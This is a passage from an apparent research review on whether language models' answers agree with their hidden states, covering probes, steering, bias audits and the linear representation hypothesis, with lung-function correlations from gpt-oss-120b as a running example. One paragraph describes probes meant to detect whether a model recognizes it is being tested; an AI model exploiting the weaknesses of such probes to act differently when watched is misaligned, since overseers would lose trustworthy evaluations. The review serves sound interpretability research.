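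However, these embeddings came from two separate OpenAI models, because GPT-4's hidden states are not public. The high correlation could again reflect what different models have in common, so Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis on an open model, Llama 3 8B, using its own hidden states. The two measures agreed when averaged by stereotype but not for individual prompts, and the agreement was stronger in the middle layers.

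They also tested whether the word associations or the embeddings better predicted GPT-4's decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The word associations were the better predictor. Each one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did the word task and made the decision in the same prompt, so its word associations could have influenced the decision, an advantage the embeddings didn't have.

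Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared each model's outputs with its embeddings, using seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation between outputs and embeddings was 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 0.39 in BERT. The version of Llama 2 without chat training gave inconsistent results. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem suggest that training a model to follow instructions is associated with a closer match between its internal representations and its outputs.

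The samples are too small to rank the models with much confidence. The reported p-values, 0.0008 and 0.054, imply about 34 data points for the chat model and 25 for BERT, so the difference between correlations of 0.55 and 0.39 could easily arise by chance. The outputs also came from different tasks, since BERT filled in a missing word and the Llama models continued a story.

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that a model often gave higher probabilities to jobs held mostly by women when its representation of a first name was more feminine, but they report that using these representations to detect bias reliably remains difficult.

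### Probabilities of the next word

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, propose a measure that lies between a model's written answers and its hidden states. The name stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. They give a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "These words are associated: man and", and read the scores it assigns to a chosen set of next words, for example "math", "algebra", "poetry" and "art". The association between a target word $t$ and a next word $v$ is

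$$p(v,t) = \frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u} e^{z(u,t)}}$$

where $z$ is the model's score and the sum covers every word in the set. An association is thus always relative to the alternatives. To measure how pleasant a word is, they subtract its average association with unpleasant words, such as "poison", from its average association with pleasant ones, such as "sunrise".

Across 398 words, this measure correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the same model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote when asked for a number from 1 to 5. Hodel and colleagues note that earlier measures of this kind predicted generated text poorly. They think theirs does better because it compares each word with alternatives.

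Here, too, an outside source predicted the model's written ratings better than the RPAM measure did. Ratings by people correlated with the written ratings at 0.89 and with the RPAM measure at 0.70, which could account for much of the 0.73 correlation between the model's two measures. If we hold the human ratings constant with the standard formula for a partial correlation, the 0.73 falls to about 0.33, so some agreement specific to the model remains, but it is much weaker.

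This matters for the lung correlations because they are most puzzling where they depart from the data. Agreement between a model's answers and its hidden states is easy to find when both reflect something most texts agree on. The question here is whether gpt-oss-120b internally represents a stronger association between FEV1 and DLCO than exists in patients. There is much less evidence about such differences between a model and the world than the headline correlations suggest.

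RPAM also relies on output probabilities and does not test the hidden states directly, so it reveals little about earlier layers.

### Similar words and correlated variables

These studies compare words, while the triplet method estimates correlations between variables. Two variables can be closely related in meaning and still be negatively correlated. For example, FEV1/FVC and total lung capacity are both basic measures of lung function that doctors often report together, so a model would be right to treat the two terms as similar. But their correlation is −0.55 in the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and −0.32 among the Taiwanese men with COPD.

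The two quantities use similar arithmetic on different things. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the hidden states for the names of variables $A$ and $B$, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_k h_{a,k}\,h_{b,k}}{\lVert h_a\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_p (A_p-\bar A)(B_p-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (A_p-\bar A)^2\,\sum_p (B_p-\bar B)^2}}$$

The first formula sums over the numbers in a hidden state and does not include any patient's values. The second sums over patients.

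Reversing a scale shows how correlation differs from similarity. A doctor could record the share of a full breath that a patient exhales in the first second (FEV1/FVC) or the share exhaled later. Switching from the first measure to the second would change the correlation with total lung capacity from −0.55 to +0.55. But both measures describe the same breath, so there is no reason for the similarity between their names and "total lung capacity" to change sign.

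Similarity doesn't reliably indicate the strength of a correlation either. KCO is DLCO divided by lung volume, so its definition ties it to lung size, but its estimated correlation with total lung capacity is only −0.09. Conversely, opinions on two different topics, climate policy and guns, had a correlation of 0.58 in Ma and Powell's survey.

Linhardt and colleagues and Kabus and colleagues both ask which item is more similar, and this shared wording can hide a difference in what the answers reflect. Linhardt and colleagues ask about words, so the answers concern the words' meanings. Kabus and colleagues ask about patients and vary their test results, so the pattern of choices can carry information about how the tests vary together. A match between answers and hidden states on the word questions is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they match on the patient questions.

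No published study appears to estimate correlations for a set of variables from a model's answers and check them against activations in the same model. Some studies make related comparisons. *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (2025) compares the similarity of questionnaire items, as calculated with language models, with correlations between people's answers to them, rather than a model's answers. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* examined activations while models judged whether two things were related. In an investment task, the balance between internal features for good and bad performance varied across three models in step with how often they chose the less frequently mentioned option. With only three models, such a match would occur by chance at least one time in six.

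Cho and colleagues' experiment on moral and economic value is the closest, because it measured the correlation between the two in both a model's ratings and its hidden states. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation in the ratings had the same sign as the correlation in an early layer but the opposite sign from that in a later layer. However, the experiment used direct ratings, with no comparison questions or fitted decision rule. It also tested only one pair of variables, so it cannot show whether the pairs most strongly correlated in a model's answers are also the most strongly correlated in its hidden states.

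## Cases where probes, interventions and answers disagree

Schiekiera and colleagues found that, for word similarity, language models' answers loosely match their hidden states on average. The two can still disagree outright in individual cases, several of which researchers have examined closely. Some of these gaps are real, but others shrink a lot when researchers ask a better question or read the output more carefully.

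### A model that answers yes to everything

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to every problem, so it was right on exactly half of them.

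A linear probe on the hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.964. The score is the chance that the probe gives a random valid conclusion a higher reading than a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. The researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not been trained on, and it scored at least 0.90 on every structure.

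The probe might have picked up on wording instead of logic, so Villuri and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

| Basis for the verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
| A separate model that encodes text | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Probe, with the premises removed from the prompt | 0.817 |
| The model's output scores for YES and NO | 0.887 |
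| Probe, full prompt | 0.964 |

The probe's score of 0.817 without the premises can't reflect validity alone, because whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises. Much of the probe's success must come from how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself, but some of it does depend on the premises. When the invalid conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

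A second task removed plausibility as a cue. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must say whether it ends up at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not indicate the correct answer. The model again answered YES every time. The probe scored 0.704 for paths of two or three moves and only 0.581 for longer ones, which probably means that the model could partly follow short paths but hardly any of the long ones. The lower score on longer paths is reassuring, because a probe that found a clear answer in every case would be suspect.

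Most of the verdict on the logic problems had in fact reached the output. The network gives each possible answer a score $z$ and answers YES whenever the margin between the two is positive:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The margins were usually higher for valid conclusions, but all 1,200 were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0 to about 2.9, a value they had chosen using other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples also raised accuracy to 81%, and this didn't require access to scores or hidden states. The examples lowered the margins so that they centered on zero.

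So the model had a strong bias toward YES, and only the increase from 0.887 to 0.964 required access to its internal representations. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that increase shrank to about 0.01 but didn't disappear. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 problems wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of them.

This kind of failure would have little effect on the triplet estimates of Kabus and colleagues. A constant bias toward "2" changes $\beta_0$ in their logistic regression, and the slope ratio doesn't use $\beta_0$. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores were almost perfectly backward in one version of the prompt where it had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. The same reversal in a triplet question would flip the sign of both slopes and leave their ratio unchanged. The method would fail only if the bias were so strong that the answers hardly varied.

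### Analogies in sermons and stories

The size of the gap depends on the task. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested small Llama 3 models on two kinds of analogy. One was between passages with parallel structures in Augustine's Latin sermons, and the other was between short stories that illustrate the same proverb. Both tasks were to rank candidates by how well they matched a given text, with a perfect ranking scoring 1.

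A probe on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on the sermons, while the model's ratings scored 0.18. Both scored about 0.35 on the stories. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted, and that it encodes narrative analogies only weakly.

The paper's own control makes the sermon result less impressive. Parallel passages tend to be close together, and ranking candidates by their distance in the sermon alone scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe may therefore have relied on position, which the prompted model didn't have because the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this clue. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 on the shuffled lists, so the parallels can be recognized from the text, but this doesn't show that the small Llama model represents them.

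The agreement between the two methods on stories is also weaker evidence than it looks. The small model's ratings placed a true match above a false one 49% of the time, which is chance. If the probe ranked similar lists, its result of 0.35 was also close to chance, and the methods agreed mainly because neither picked up much signal.

### When the question changes the state

Asking a question adds text to the prompt, and the network computes new hidden states for that text. An answer may therefore reflect a state that didn't exist before the question.

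Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured this for four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they copied the conversation, added a question such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", and calculated the average rating from the model's output probabilities. The question appeared only in the copy, so it couldn't affect later turns.

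The wellbeing probe comes from comparing each model's average hidden states when it answers neutral questions under instructions to be happy and under instructions to be sad. The other probes were made in the same way. As a check, the models were steered along each probe's direction, and a separate model had to pick the happier (or more focused, and so on) of two responses. It chose correctly in 82% of cases for the median combination of model and state.

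They then read each probe twice, once over the model's last ordinary response before the rating question and once after the question, just before the model gave its rating. In the first reading, the rating had a significant positive association with the matching probe in 13 of the 32 combinations, and the probe explained 2.0% of the rating's variance in those. In the second, 19 combinations had such an association, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variance. These percentages leave out the combinations with no significant association, so they overstate how well a typical rating tracks its probe.

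The rating question also moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The shift varied enough between conversations to change their order substantially, whereas a uniform shift would have been harmless. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive responses normally correlated at 0.50. When the rating question replaced the user's real next message, the score at the start of the answer correlated at only 0.12 with the score at the start of the response to the real message. A question about the length of the last response, which has nothing to do with mood, had almost the same effect.

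The match may be closer after the question because the model bases its rating on whatever state the question produces. Alternatively, the probe may partly pick up the rating the model is about to give, since the probe's reading and the rating come from the same calculation. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this second possibility, which would make the 13.6% less informative but would not affect the 2.0%.

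Steering gave some evidence that the models use these directions. Pushing along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, with an average change of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. In two of the smaller models, the researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in four of the eight cases.

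The ratings were barely specific to the state being rated. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance, although a more sensitive test found a slight preference for the right probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of how the user seemed. This resemblance was weaker in larger models, but their ratings were no more specific to the state being rated.

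These are ratings of affective states, not estimates of how two variables in the world are correlated. However, the study does include a small comparison of correlations between ratings and correlations between probe scores. Across conversations, the ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the correlations between the corresponding probe scores averaged −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the four states rise and fall together, which the probe scores don't support.

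A question can't change what training stored in a model's weights, so the problem is less serious for medical knowledge than for a passing state. It still affects how to check the lung correlations. The internal association between FEV1 and DLCO, as measured by probes, could differ between a prompt that only describes patients and one that also tells the model to infer missing values and expect high correlations. If this association matched the model's answers only under the second prompt, the instructions might have created it.

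### Biases that ordinary tests miss

Auditors often test a model for bias by changing a detail in the input, such as "male" to "female", and comparing the outputs. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed the model's internal representation instead. They removed the existing gender component from the hidden state, added a gender direction at strengths from −1 to 1, and measured bias as the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs. They did the same for race.

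In two of the four simulated tasks, university admissions and medical exam questions, both methods found little bias, mostly below one percentage point. The methods disagreed on the other two, credit scoring and criminal trials.

In the credit task, the models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad risks. The table gives women's predicted risk minus men's, in percentage points:

| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered first names | Steering |
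|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender had almost no effect, while steering suggested a clear disadvantage for men. Cyberey and colleagues then added first names to the profiles. With names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys, the difference grew to 4.3 points, close to the steering result. A test based only on inputs and answers could therefore find the bias, but it needed the right inputs, which the researchers tried because of the steering result.

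The effect sizes are hard to compare. The researchers scaled the steering strength using a separate set of gendered texts, and a different scale would have given a different slope. The names also suggest age and ethnicity, so they don't test gender alone. For Llama 3.1, including names that are up to 10% mixed cut the difference from 4.3 to 1.3 points, which seems too large a drop for such a small change in gender alone.

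The results were more confusing in the trial task, where each model decided whether to convict a defendant from one quoted remark, in either African American Language or mainstream English. For Saul-7B, a model specialized in law, dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering toward the Black end of a race direction raised it by 19.7 points. When Cyberey and colleagues built the direction from a different set of texts, steering raised the rate by only 4.6 points. They attribute the difference to the two directions coming from different layers and having different scales. In the other three models, the two directions gave similar results.

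When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Steering had the opposite effect every time. Training may have made the models more careful when a prompt mentions race, and steering may bypass this. Alternatively, the race direction, which came from dialect or from texts about identity, may also capture style. The audit's results don't show which explanation is right, and the two would lead to quite different conclusions about how the models treat real defendants.

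### Task preferences that a probe reads well and steering moves little

The disagreement can also be between a probe and steering. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on Gemma 3 27B, follows a procedure with much in common with the triplet method. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, for example a math problem or a piece of fiction. The author then gave each task a utility $\mu$, fitted so that the probability of choosing task A over task B is

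$$P(A) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A probe then had to predict the utilities of new tasks from hidden states recorded while the model read one task at a time.

The probe's readings correlated with the utilities at 0.86, and at 0.82 for topics left out of its training. A separate text encoder reached only 0.35 on new topics, so the probe was detecting more than the task's topic. Its readings also changed with the model's preferences. Given a prompt such as "You hate cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese less often, and the probe's readings for those tasks fell too. Across tasks on the topics the prompts mentioned, changes in the model's choices and in the probe's readings correlated at 0.95. The probe failed when the model played a sadist, as its readings correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.16.

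Steering along the same direction had a modest effect. When the model was already undecided between two tasks, it shifted the probability of choosing one by about 17%, while steering along a random direction changed almost nothing. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. The author calls the evidence that this direction drives the choices weak. The direction may be one of several influences, or the steering may have been applied to the wrong part of the computation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies similar tests to Gemma and to a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B.

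The report also repeated the probe experiment, apparently without steering, on gpt-oss-120b, the model used for the lung correlations. The probe's readings correlated with the utilities at 0.915, so quantities fitted to this model's choices can match its hidden states very closely, at least for preferences. But this correlation concerns only how tasks rank on one scale, not how two separate variables are related.

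### Reasons to doubt a probe

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart the matching ones were, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the bracket due to close next made performance collapse.

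Larger models show milder versions of this. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often identify a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B's internal representations, but the directions they found had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements down into smaller features and removes some of them. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those that best matched the probe's direction.

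Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe does not prove that an association is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the model's count, though probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count easily, but swapping those states had no effect.

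Probes also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on hidden states from models that had just read the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" It scored 0.815 at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the question asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same probe fell to 0.650, and the models' own verdicts scored 0.665. Because these two scores were so close, someone comparing them might have concluded that the models could no longer judge the answers.

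The judgment was still there. A new probe trained on the changed question scored 0.805. Jang and colleagues could also repair the old one without any new labels. They compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions in which these differed most, and removed those directions from the probe:

$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

Here $w$ contains the original probe's weights, and the columns of $E$ are the removed directions. The repaired probe scored 0.802. The problem appeared only late in the network. Halfway through, a probe trained on the original question worked about equally well for both.

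*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers build these probes by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind, wrapped the same tasks in all 36 pairings, and built a probe from each pairing. Larger Qwen2.5 models got higher scores with one pairing (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of model size) and lower scores with another (−0.82). Each correlation comes from only four models, so either alone would be weak evidence, but the sign also changed with the wording in two other model families.

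Two directions built from different pairings had an average cosine of only 0.37, although they were supposed to represent the same concept, compared with 0.9995 for two built from the same pairing but different tasks. This is a serious problem for defining the association between FEV1 and DLCO by the angle between their directions. If medical directions vary as much, even two directions for FEV1 would have a cosine of about 0.37. A cosine of 0.3 between FEV1 and DLCO could then mean that the network hardly distinguishes them, or only that the two sets of prompts had similar wording. Varying the prompts would help, but adding patients to the same prompts would not.

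### Reasons to doubt steering

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Steering avoids this problem because it only counts as evidence if the output changes. But the output may change for reasons that don't apply when the model runs normally.

Suppose one number in a model's hidden state never goes above 3 on real prompts, and a later layer raises the DLCO estimate whenever that number is above 5. This rule has no effect in normal use, but if an intervention meant to raise FEV1 also raises the number to 6, the DLCO estimate rises too. The researcher then records an association between FEV1 and DLCO that plays no part in the model's ordinary answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways and explains how they can lead to false claims about a network's natural mechanisms, although not every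 unnatural state is harmful in this way.

Curved representations cause a related problem, because the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle lies inside the circle, where there may be no natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) demonstrates this with two groups of hidden states, one from which a model predicts numbers around 300 and one from which it predicts numbers around 700. Moving states in a straight line from the first group toward the second brought the average prediction to 500, but the predictions were far more spread out than they should have been.

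An intervention that has exactly the intended effect may still not reproduce what the model does by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from the premise that different interventions can have the same effect on behavior, so a successful intervention doesn't show which representation the model naturally uses.

These objections apply more strongly to some of the studies above than to others. The audit with steering vectors kept its interventions within a range set by real texts. Steering changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding first names changed it by up to 0.07. This is decent evidence that the gender direction didn't disturb much else in the credit task, but it doesn't settle whether the race direction in the trial task represents race.

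### Whether internals or behavior should be the standard

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start by observing a model's behavior in many different situations, and use those observations to guide and interpret work on its internals. They object to finding a representation inside a model, checking it against a list of features that beliefs or desires should have, and concluding that the model has that belief or desire.

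Their main complaint is that probes can't rule out rival explanations. A probe trained to detect true statements might instead be detecting statements that most experts believe, because the two largely overlap in the training examples. Similarly, the probes for the lung variables FEV1 and DLCO might both pick up how ill a patient seems overall. Their readings would then correlate strongly even if the network had learned nothing specific about how the two tests are related.

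They also distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Either state would guide what the lawyer says in court, so telling them apart requires seeing what the lawyer says elsewhere or when the stakes change. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b might use a correlation of 0.72 in the triplet questions because it was prompted to expect high correlations, but use a much lower one when predicting a patient's DLCO for another purpose. A probe applied during the triplet questions would not reveal this difference, but a wider set of questions could.

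Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers learned only by watching fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. When they tried local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

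Two of the experiments above fit this argument well. Qwen3-0.6B seemed to have knowledge it never expressed until researchers gave it four worked examples, and Llama 3.1 seemed nearly free of gender bias in credit scoring until researchers tried strongly gendered names. In both cases, better tests of the models' answers closed most of the gap between those answers and the internals. But the researchers' findings from the output scores and hidden states gave them good reason to run those tests. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals is worth pursuing, but they object to treating it as the largest part of the explanation.

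Friedman and Duede's argument also has less force against claims more modest than belief. If two probe readings correlate at 0.4 over a given set of prompts, that is a fact about the network regardless of the model's answers. Behavioral evidence becomes necessary when claiming that the model relies on this association or believes the two variables are related. Claims based on answers should also go no further than their evidence supports. The triplet answers come from a single wording and one kind of task, far less variety than Friedman and Duede ask for.

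A wider range of questions would still miss an association that affects none of the answers. A doctor who only wants reliable advice could ignore such an association, but an auditor might not be able to, because further training could make it affect the answers. The link between grammar and morality that Cho and colleagues suspect in closed models would be an example.

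## Linear and non-linear structure found inside language models

Measuring an internal association by the angle between two directions or by the readings of two linear probes assumes that a network gives each variable its own direction. If a network stored FEV1 as a position on a circle or as the length of its hidden state, neither measure would describe the association correctly. Researchers have found both linear and curved structure in language models, sometimes for the same quantity in the same model.

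### The linear representation hypothesis

As Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe it, the hypothesis makes two claims. Every concept a language model represents lies along a single line, and a hidden state is a sum of a few such concepts:

$$h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3 + \dots$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the $x_i$ are zero for any given text.

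Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, about all the features a network uses, from a weak version, about some of them. One counterexample refutes the strong version. Almost nothing could refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". The survey therefore proposes a claim about one feature $y$, in one model, at one place in the network, over one set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ keep the average error within a chosen tolerance:

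$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{error}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention.

Even the strong version of the hypothesis doesn't specify how two variables are related, because a network could store FEV1 and DLCO along two straight directions and connect them by a curved rule. A network could also store variables non-linearly and connect them by a straight rule, as in the earlier example of a network that stores cubes, so the straight boundaries that Kabus and colleagues found are not evidence for the hypothesis.

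### Facts that a single linear map can reproduce

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a hidden state $s$ at the musician's name into a final hidden state $o$, from which it predicts "trumpet". In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether one formula could replace all the layers in between:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

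They calculated $W$ from the network's derivatives, which measure how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly, and averaged these over eight examples of the relation. They tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, an early open model, using only facts the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did badly on others, such as the link from a company to its CEO, even though the model itself answered correctly.

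The formula is better at predicting which answer the model ranks first than at predicting the margin. The derivatives underestimated the size of the changes in $o$, so the formula multiplies them by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1. A prediction also counted as correct whenever the first token of the answer matched. This kind of linearity would not be enough to establish a figure such as 0.72.

The linear formula's success still varies widely between relations in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the formula agreed with OLMo-3-7B's answers 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They could largely predict which relations would work without looking at the relation. They built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and checked how highly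 it ranked the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, this had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success. A linear map seems to work best when the subject alone already makes the answer likely, as France does with Paris.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. When the model named the university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could score well without distinguishing between the people.

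Language models' outputs also have linear structure. Peng, An and colleagues (2025, *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*) replaced X with 10,000 different words in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They fitted a linear map from a Llama model's scores for cities to its scores for countries, then tested it on words they had set aside.

| Scores predicted from other scores | Correlation with actual scores | Strongest weight is on the right answer |
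|---|---|---|
| Country from city | 0.89 | 42% |
| Company from CEO | 0.55 | 9% |
| "X+2=" from "X+1=" | 0.93 | 0% |

The arithmetic pair has the highest correlation but the worst weights. The map linked "X+1=3" most strongly to "X+2=3", although the correct match is "X+2=4". As with linear surrogates, good predictions don't guarantee the right weights. The wrong weights also affected how a model generalized from new facts. After training on facts about cities, the model often favored the matching country, but learning that someone lived in Indianapolis made it favor India.

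### Probes for gender, race and class

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, along with details about someone else, such as a rich neighbor. They trained linear probes to read the user's attributes from four models. In the three largest, including gpt-oss-20b, the probes scored over 0.98 for all three attributes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

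This is strong evidence that the information is linearly readable, but an attribute with only two values is a weak test of linear structure. A probe that separates rich from poor users shows that a flat boundary fits between the two groups, but it doesn't show where the probe would place a middle-income user.

The researchers' test with occupations does involve intermediate values, because they applied the same probes to users who mentioned only their job. In gpt-oss-20b, the gender reading had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of women in the occupation, and the class reading had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the occupation's median wage. Rank correlations compare only order, so these results show that the readings put occupations in much the same order as the workforce data, but not that the readings are proportional to the data.

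Steering along these directions also changed the model's outputs. For example, steering along the race direction shifted its guess about a user's parents' country of origin between Nigeria and France.

### A different linear map for each input

The network could still be almost linear near any one company, even though the linear formula fails on CEOs. Most smooth functions are nearly straight over a short enough range. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has a slope of 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$, so no single slope works for both.

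One can even write $x^2$ exactly as a multiple of $x$, if the multiplier may change. It is 1 at $x=1$ and 3 at $x=3$. The same trick works for any function of a hidden state $h$ that isn't all zeros:

$$f(h) = A(h)\,h, \qquad A(h) = \frac{f(h)\,h^\top}{h^\top h}$$

Every network equals a linear map at each input, so saying this of a particular network is uninformative until someone measures how much the map changes between inputs. The formula from Hernandez and colleagues works when the derivatives for eight subjects are similar enough to average.

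Suppose a model's estimate of DLCO rises by 0.9 for each unit of FEV1 below the average and by 0.2 for each unit above it. Every patient then has an exact linear map. Under rule A (fill in, ordinary distance), triplet questions with the reference patients at −0.5 and +0.5 give a slope ratio of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.5)}{1} = 0.55$$

The fit would be perfect, although 0.55 is the right slope for nobody.

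Language models recalculate attention for every text, so their maps are normally input-specific. This is one way the prompt's reminder about high correlations could change the slope connecting two variables.

### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues found a clear exception to the first claim of the hypothesis. In several language models, the hidden states for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months, so no single direction can capture either arrangement.

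If the days are numbered from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, Monday and Sunday are six steps apart, further than any other pair. If the days are instead spaced evenly around a circle, Monday and Sunday are neighbors, 51 degrees apart. A linear probe trained to read the day's number from this circle explains 66% of the variance, but it places Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Its readings are 3.0 for Monday, 1.8 for Tuesday, 2.2 for Wednesday, 4.0 for Thursday, 5.8 for Friday, 6.2 for Saturday and 5.0 for Sunday.

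Triplet questions reveal the circle for only some pairs of reference days. The table lists the answer to "Which is closer?" for each possible third day.

| Reference days and layout | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Saturday, line | Tue | Tue | Tue | tie | Sat | Sat | Sat |
| Tuesday or Saturday, circle | Tue | Tue | Tue | tie | Sat | Sat | Sat |
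| Monday or Wednesday, line | Mon | tie | Wed | Wed | Wed | Wed | Wed |
| Monday or Wednesday, circle | Mon | tie | Wed | Wed | Wed | Mon | Mon |

With Tuesday and Saturday, the answers are the same on a line and a circle, so a linear fit would be perfect and would wrongly suggest that the days lie on a line. With Monday and Wednesday, the answer on the circle switches back at the weekend, so no single boundary can fit the answers.

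To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with the other day's. The circle therefore encodes which day the question names, but the experiment doesn't show that the network finds the answer by moving around the circle.

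Llama 3.1 8B seems to use a different method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when the model is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", about as accurately as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made the model answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle appeared only several layers after the sum.

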